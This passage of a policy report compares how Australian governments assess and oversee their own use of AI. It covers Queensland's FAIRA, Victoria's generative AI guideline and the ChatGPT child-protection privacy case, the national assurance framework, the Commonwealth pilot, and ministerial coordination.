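| Clarify when to use FAIRA, what alternatives must cover and how to assess lower-risk systems | Customer services: create FAIRA LITE, update the guidance and make FAIRA or FAIRA LITE compulsory |
| Evaluate whether the policy works | Customer services: use the existing policy review process |
| Learn more about AI use and risks across government | Customer services: collect data from the compulsory FAIRA forms |
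| Improve the transport department's governance and its knowledge of its AI systems | Transport: introduce central governance by March 2027 |
| Monitor QChat and train staff | Transport: start monitoring and finish an education campaign by the end of 2025 |
| Give agencies QChat's data on unsafe content | Customer services: add the data to its regular reports to agencies |
| Assess the ethical risks of all AI systems | Transport: complete a FAIRA for the cameras and QChat by the end of 2025 |

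As promised, the customer services department introduced a shorter form, FAIRA LITE, and made it compulsory to do an assessment based on FAIRA. However, the shorter form does not help agencies that already run low-risk systems. The new policy leaves reporting to a separate standard that only government employees can read, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much the department now knows about AI use. The transport department said its own audit and risk committee would track its progress.

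The gaps became public because the auditors chose to examine this department. Auditor-General Rachel Vagg told the parliamentary committee that she was the "ultimate final checking point" and that agencies should have their own checks. When a committee member asked about AI in hardship grants for victims of natural disasters, Vagg said she had not reviewed its use there.

### Victoria

Victoria's main rules are in an administrative guideline, *The safe and responsible use of Generative AI* (Victorian Government, 2024), which the head of the Department of Premier and Cabinet issued in November 2024. It covers the use of generative AI by public service bodies and public entities. It does not cover other kinds of AI, such as a camera system that only recognises offences.

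Despite its name, the guideline sets minimum requirements. An organisation that departs from it must give the head of the department written reasons, and staff who ignore it may breach their code of conduct. It contains six safeguards:

- Staff should use tools approved by their organisation ahead of publicly available ones.
- Staff may enter only public information into unapproved tools, and must respect the limits set for approved ones.
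- Organisations must make staff aware of the risks and their responsibilities.
- Organisations must monitor how staff use the tools.
- Staff remain responsible for the accuracy and quality of their work.
- Everyone must continue to follow existing laws, including those on privacy, human rights and public records.

An organisation must carry out privacy, cyber security and legal assessments before it approves a tool. Under the guideline, staff should not use generative AI to make decisions or undertake assessments. The guideline does not require outside review. Victoria planned a broader AI assurance framework, but in mid-2026 the Victorian Government still described the tool for applying the national framework as under development.

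### The child protection case

The guideline followed a serious privacy incident, which the Department of Families, Fairness and Housing reported in December 2023 to the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), the state public sector's privacy and information security regulator. According to OVIC's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), a worker had used ChatGPT while drafting a report for a Children's Court case about a young child whose parents faced charges related to sexual offences.

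The worker had entered sensitive personal information into ChatGPT. According to iTnews' *Vic case worker used ChatGPT to draft child protection report*, the report contained inaccuracies that played down the risks to the child, although OVIC found that they did not change the outcome of the case. IDM's *Victorian agency breaches privacy through use of ChatGPT* reported that OVIC found the department had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that personal information was accurate or to protect it from unauthorised disclosure.

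OVIC ordered the department to ban such tools and block access to several, including ChatGPT and Copilot. The block was to last two years, according to HRD's *ChatGPT-generated report leads to GenAI ban at DFFH*.

OVIC's current guidance for the whole public sector dates from June 2026. Under OVIC's *Use of publicly available Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026), staff should not enter any personal information into public tools, such as the free version of ChatGPT. Organisations should assess the security risks before allowing these tools, and should notify OVIC if anyone enters information that is not already public or approved for release.

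OVIC's *Use of enterprise Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026) covers tools that an organisation buys and runs in its own secure environment. OVIC expects organisations to complete a security risk assessment and privacy impact assessments before buying a tool. A single privacy assessment for the whole product will probably not be enough, because teams may use it for different purposes. Organisations should also train staff, prepare for incidents and report them to OVIC.

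OVIC warns that AI can cause harm even when it does not make the decision. In a hypothetical example, a complaints officer uses AI to shorten a 20-page complaint to two pages and sends the summary to the department concerned. The summary omits important allegations and minimises the harm. The complainant wants $20,000 in compensation, but the department treats the matter as trivial and offers $1,000. OVIC says the officer's organisation would probably have breached the privacy principle on accuracy.

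OVIC's expectations are guidance, but they are based on privacy principles that are law. Under the guidance for enterprise tools, organisations should be careful when AI contributes to a decision. This is less strict than the state guideline, but the guideline still applies, so an organisation that wants to use generative AI in this way may have to explain why in writing.

### The smaller governments

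South Australia's guideline on generative AI applies to all state agencies and to suppliers with access to government resources, according to the Audit Office of South Australia's *Using artificial intelligence* (2025). Tasmania's guidance recommends a consistent approach to responsible AI use, as the Queensland Audit Office noted in its comparison of the states and territories.

The Australian Capital Territory and most other governments agreed at a February 2024 meeting to develop a national AI assurance framework. The Northern Territory did not attend, but the resulting framework is meant for all state and territory governments. It only makes recommendations, so any binding duties in the two territories must come from their own rules and laws.

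### A public chatbot under each set of rules

The table applies each government's rules to the NSW example of a chatbot that helps people apply for services, assuming it uses generative AI and does not decide applications. In Western Australia, the new privacy law could also apply if officials relied on the chatbot's output when making a decision.

| Government | What the chatbot would need |
|---|---|
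| Commonwealth | From 15 December 2026, a named owner, a register entry and an impact assessment before deployment. No compulsory outside review. |
| New South Wales | An assessment under the AIAF, which would rate it high, and review by the AI Review Committee. |
| Western Australia | A self-assessment approved by the AI Accountable Officer, and a notice telling users that they are dealing with AI. Board review if it meets any of the triggers. |
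| Queensland | A full FAIRA or an agreed equivalent, even for a trial. No compulsory outside review. |
| Victoria | Privacy, cyber security and legal assessments before the organisation approves the tool. No compulsory outside review. |
| South Australia | Compliance with the generative AI guideline, including by suppliers with access to government resources. |
| Tasmania | Attention to the state's recommendations on responsible use. |
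| Australian Capital Territory and Northern Territory | Compliance with the territory's own rules, with the national framework as guidance. |

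## How the governments coordinate, and who influenced whom

Ministers try to keep the governments' AI rules compatible through the Data and Digital Ministers Meeting (DDMM). Under its *Terms of Reference*, each of the nine Australian governments and New Zealand has one ministerial representative, and a Commonwealth minister chairs. The ministers meet quarterly and decide by consensus wherever possible. They report to National Cabinet, the forum of the prime minister, premiers and chief ministers, which can also give them tasks.

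Under the terms of reference, the ministers cannot bind a government or penalise one that ignores an agreement. Their decisions about AI therefore have no effect on an agency until its own government writes them into its rules. New Zealand takes part in the discussions but is not a party to the communiqués, the short public statements of what ministers agreed.

### A year of negotiation

On 23 June, the Data and Digital Ministers Meeting (2023) agreed to work towards a consistent national approach to governments' use of AI. On 29 September, it agreed on principles that committed governments to collaborate, align their approaches to ethical use and keep improving as the technology changed (Data and Digital Ministers Meeting, 2023). These principles were separate from the eight AI Ethics Principles.

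The Commonwealth and New South Wales jointly chaired the working group that developed the details. The group used the NSW AI Assurance Framework as its baseline, according to the Digital Transformation Agency (2024).

In Sydney on 23 February, the Data and Digital Ministers Meeting (2024) agreed on an initial framework that included "common assurance processes". The final version is looser, with no shared form, risk scale or review body. Each government develops its own process and aligns it with the framework. The Data and Digital Ministers Meeting (2024) endorsed this version in Darwin on 21 June, with officials standing in for the South Australian and Tasmanian ministers.

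### What the framework contains

The Australian Government's *National framework for the assurance of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) begins with five "cornerstones" that governments should consider when they apply the ethics principles:

- Governance: governments should adapt their existing decision-making structures to AI. Policy or business areas should lead AI projects, with technologists in support.
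- Data governance: data should be reliable, accurate and representative.
- A risk-based approach: governments should assess each use separately, with little paperwork for low-risk uses.
- Standards: governments should follow relevant AI standards where practical.
- Procurement: contracts should make clear who is accountable and give the government the information and test results it needs.

It then lists 27 practices under the eight ethics principles.

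| Principle | Practices |
|---|---|
| Wellbeing | Document the purpose; consult the people affected; assess the impact |
| Human-centred values | Comply with human rights protections; include diverse perspectives; ensure digital inclusion |
| Fairness | Define fairness for the specific use; comply with anti-discrimination rules; ensure good data and design |
| Privacy and security | Comply with privacy rules; minimise and protect personal information; secure systems and data |
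| Reliability and safety | Use suitable data; run pilots; test; monitor; be ready to switch the system off |
| Transparency and explainability | Disclose AI use and keep a register; keep reliable records; explain results; support frontline staff |
| Contestability | Understand the law on administrative decisions; tell people about their rights and how to object |
| Accountability | Assign clear roles; train staff; encourage open discussion of risk; avoid relying too heavily on AI |

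To avoid disputes over definitions, the framework suggests practical signs that a project needs assurance. For example, a project needs it if the vendor describes the product as AI or members of the public believe the product uses AI.

The framework adds few firm duties. Only four practices begin with what governments "will" do, and all four concern existing human rights protections, anti-discrimination rules, privacy rules and administrative law. Most of the others use "should". The main exception is that governments "must" make sure someone catches and deals with incorrect AI outputs. For high-risk uses, governments should "consider" oversight by an internal or external body, so the framework turned New South Wales's compulsory outside review into one option among several.

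The national framework's practice on registers is an example of this looseness. Governments should keep a register of when they use AI, for what purpose and with what limitations, but the framework does not require the register to be public, so a government can follow the practice without giving residents a list of the systems that affect them. The Commonwealth, Western Australia and New South Wales have registers or are setting them up, though some NSW agencies list only the uses they have assessed. Queensland had no complete register in 2025.

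### What New South Wales contributed

The NSW Government said in *New AI framework upholds safe use of transformative technology* that its safeguards had "formed the foundation for a national model". The Commonwealth's account supports this claim. Besides the DTA's statement about the baseline, the national framework lists the NSW procedure as a source and uses it as its example of self-assessment. The framework also calls New South Wales the first government in the world to mandate an AI assurance framework, but this overlooks Canada's compulsory assessment of automated decision systems.

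The Commonwealth contributed at least as much. Commonwealth bodies produced the other five publications that the framework lists as sources for its practices, one of them with the Gradient Institute, a research organisation. Although New South Wales still had its own five ethics principles in 2024, the national framework used the Commonwealth's eight. The framework drew on New South Wales's experience of assessing projects but left out the compulsory parts of the state's procedure.

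The WA Government states in its AI policy that it based the text on content from New South Wales and the Commonwealth industry department. Its separate assessment form does not include this credit, but three of the form's triggers for outside review (cost, residual risk and digital funding) match the NSW triggers of 2022. Western Australia published its policy in March 2024, three months before the ministers released the national framework, so its borrowing from New South Wales did not depend on the finished framework.

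The only evidence that New South Wales influenced the Australian Capital Territory is a close resemblance between their requirements. The ACT Government's *AI Assurance Self Assessment Template Draft*, which a union has put online, assigns responsibility for the AI's decisions, the project's outcomes, the system's technical performance and its data to four different people. New South Wales divided responsibility in the same way in 2022. Both also exempted widely available commercial products, although the ACT draft covers generative AI even in unmodified products. The draft's questions follow the Commonwealth's eight principles. Such a specific match with New South Wales is unlikely to be a coincidence, but the draft does not show whether the territory copied New South Wales directly or what it finally adopted.

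### The Commonwealth's pilot

The Commonwealth's own assessment tool began with a taskforce that the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) and the industry department led from September 2023 to June 2024, while the governments were negotiating the national framework. The DTA's *Pilot Australian Government artificial intelligence (AI) assurance framework* presented the taskforce's draft as a way to put the nationally agreed principles into practice. Twenty-one agencies volunteered to test the draft from September to November 2024.

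The draft had several features in common with the NSW procedure of 2022, but not all of them survived.

| Feature | NSW procedure, 2022 | Commonwealth pilot, 2024 | Commonwealth tool, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | Compulsory | Voluntary | Compulsory for new uses in scope from 15 December 2026 |
| Cost threshold | Outside review above $5 million | Assessment above $10 million | None |
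| Risk that determines scrutiny | Residual | Residual | Inherent |
| Outside review | Compulsory if a project met any trigger | Optional if residual risk was high | Not compulsory |

Even the shared features are weak evidence of borrowing. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) said it chose the $10 million threshold to match other Commonwealth digital policies. Its current guidance suggests dividing responsibility for a system among several suitably senior and skilled officers, which resembles the four Responsible Officers in New South Wales. But the DTA makes this optional, and many organisations divide responsibilities simply because it is good management. The documented link to New South Wales is through the national framework.

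Agencies reported 43 assessments during the pilot. Of these, 22 ended after the short threshold stage, 14 went further, and agencies did not specify the type of the other seven. None of the 14 longer assessments was complete by the end of the pilot, and none had passed legal review, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Context, data and rationale*. In about two-thirds of the 23 survey responses, participants said the tool had revealed risks that existing processes would have missed, and in around 40% they said the assessment had led to changes to the project. Most participants took no more than five working days to fill in the form, though one assessment took more than 20 days and involved over 20 officials.

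Rating the risks was the hardest part. The Digital Transformation Agency's (DTA's) *Findings and recommendations* explained that staff had to judge both the danger and how well the planned safeguards would work, which made the ratings more subjective. The DTA also found that less experienced officers tended to underrate or overlook risks. This is why the final tool focuses on inherent risk. New South Wales moved away from agencies' own ratings in its January 2026 redesign, a month after the DTA published the tool. Both governments had found that staff rated risks inconsistently, so each could have made its change without copying the other.

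The pilot led to other changes. Agencies thought the draft covered almost any decision that AI influenced, so the final policy refers to administrative decisions. Some wanted to exempt existing systems, but the DTA refused because a two-tier system would undermine public trust. It gave agencies extra time instead. It also renamed the "assurance framework" an "impact assessment tool", partly because participants confused it with the national framework. The Digital Transformation Agency (2025) released the pilot report on 17 November, about a year after testing ended, and published the final tool two weeks later.

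The DTA's least convincing conclusion from the pilot was that there was no strong evidence that high-risk uses needed central oversight, since agencies had reported only two such uses. The agencies were volunteers, most tested simple projects at an early stage, and the DTA acknowledged that some agencies may have mistaken risky uses for low-risk ones. The pilot therefore could not show whether an outside reviewer would catch serious problems.

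The Commonwealth has since moved closer to the NSW model. The Australian Government's timeline for its public service AI plan includes an "AI Review Committee", scheduled between December 2025 and December 2026, and a central register of generative AI assessments by July 2026. The committee has the same name as the NSW one, but the timeline does not specify its powers, so this does not show that the Commonwealth is adopting the NSW system of review.

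### Influence on New South Wales

The NSW Government said it redesigned its AI assessment in 2026 partly to align with the national framework, which the earlier NSW procedure had helped shape. It also cited the European Union's AI Act as an influence.

The state's switch to Australia's AI Ethics Principles in July 2026 is a clearer case. Gliddon reported that the state switched to be consistent with the rest of the country. Its new requirement for accountable officials may also have come from the Commonwealth, which introduced its own two years earlier, but the only evidence for this is the order of events.

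### What the ministers have done since 2024

In the national framework, governments promised to share what they learned and include it in future versions. The published framework is still version 1.0, dated 21 June 2024.

The ministers' attention has meanwhile shifted from assurance to adoption. On 7 February, the Data and Digital Ministers Meeting (2025) agreed to look for opportunities to collaborate on emerging technologies, but made no separate decision on AI. On 22 August, the Data and Digital Ministers Meeting (2025) agreed to hold an AI innovation workshop later that year to bring governments together with technology leaders and support the use of AI in the public sector. The communiqué listed the workshop under "Productivity and Efficiency".

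On 27 February, the Data and Digital Ministers Meeting (2026) made emerging technologies, including AI, a standing agenda item. Its communiqué does not mention the workshop's results or list AI among the year's priorities. The Department of Finance's *Data and Digital Ministers Meeting advances national priorities* (2026) linked the new item to AI's growing role in government efficiency and services.

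The latest communiqué from the Data and Digital Ministers Meeting (2026), issued on 4 September, records no decision on AI. Ministers may have discussed it, since communiqués mainly record outcomes. But more than two years after releasing the framework, they have not announced a revision of it or a review of how governments are applying it.

### Should the rules be more uniform?

Governments have good reasons to want a loose framework. They run different services under different laws. Western Australia has privacy legislation on automated decisions, for example, while the Commonwealth needs rules that work for visas and tax. Separate rules are also easier to correct. New South Wales has revised its procedure twice since 2022 and Queensland has added a shorter assessment, each without first needing the other eight governments to agree.

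The ministers have also seen a detailed national scheme fail. Their September 2026 communiqué noted a review of the Data Availability and Transparency Act 2022, a Commonwealth law meant to increase data sharing. The review found that the Act had not done so, reflecting its complexity and prescriptive design, and that nobody had shared any data under it. The comparison with AI rules is limited, because an agency that found the Act too difficult could choose not to use it. Agencies have stronger reasons to keep using AI, even if they must first complete a demanding assessment.

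In *National Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Government*, a joint release with Husic and Dib, Commonwealth minister Katy Gallagher said people should be able to live anywhere in Australia "without anticipating operational differences between governments' use of AI". The current rules do not achieve this. A public chatbot that helps people apply for services needs outside review in New South Wales but not in Queensland or Victoria, although a wrong answer could do the same harm in all three.

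Different rules also create work for suppliers. Gilbert + Tobin's *NSW Government Artificial Intelligence Assurance Framework* noted that companies selling AI to the state would have to cooperate with agencies throughout the assessment. A company that sells the same product to several governments may have to provide evidence for several assessments. The DTA's pilot report warned that inconsistent governance in Commonwealth agencies can leave gaps in how they identify and manage risks. The same problem can arise between governments.

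The ministers took a middle course on digital credentials. In February 2026 they agreed on common technical standards so that one state's systems could read another's digital driver licence, but left each government to decide when to introduce them. Governments are under less pressure to do the same for AI, because incompatible AI assessments can go unnoticed for years, while a licence that another state cannot read causes an obvious problem.

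The nine governments could still agree on a few minimum requirements, such as what a register must record and which uses always count as high-risk, and each keep its own forms and review bodies. Outsiders could then compare governments, and suppliers could reuse more of their evidence. Neither of the 2026 communiqués mentions such a plan.
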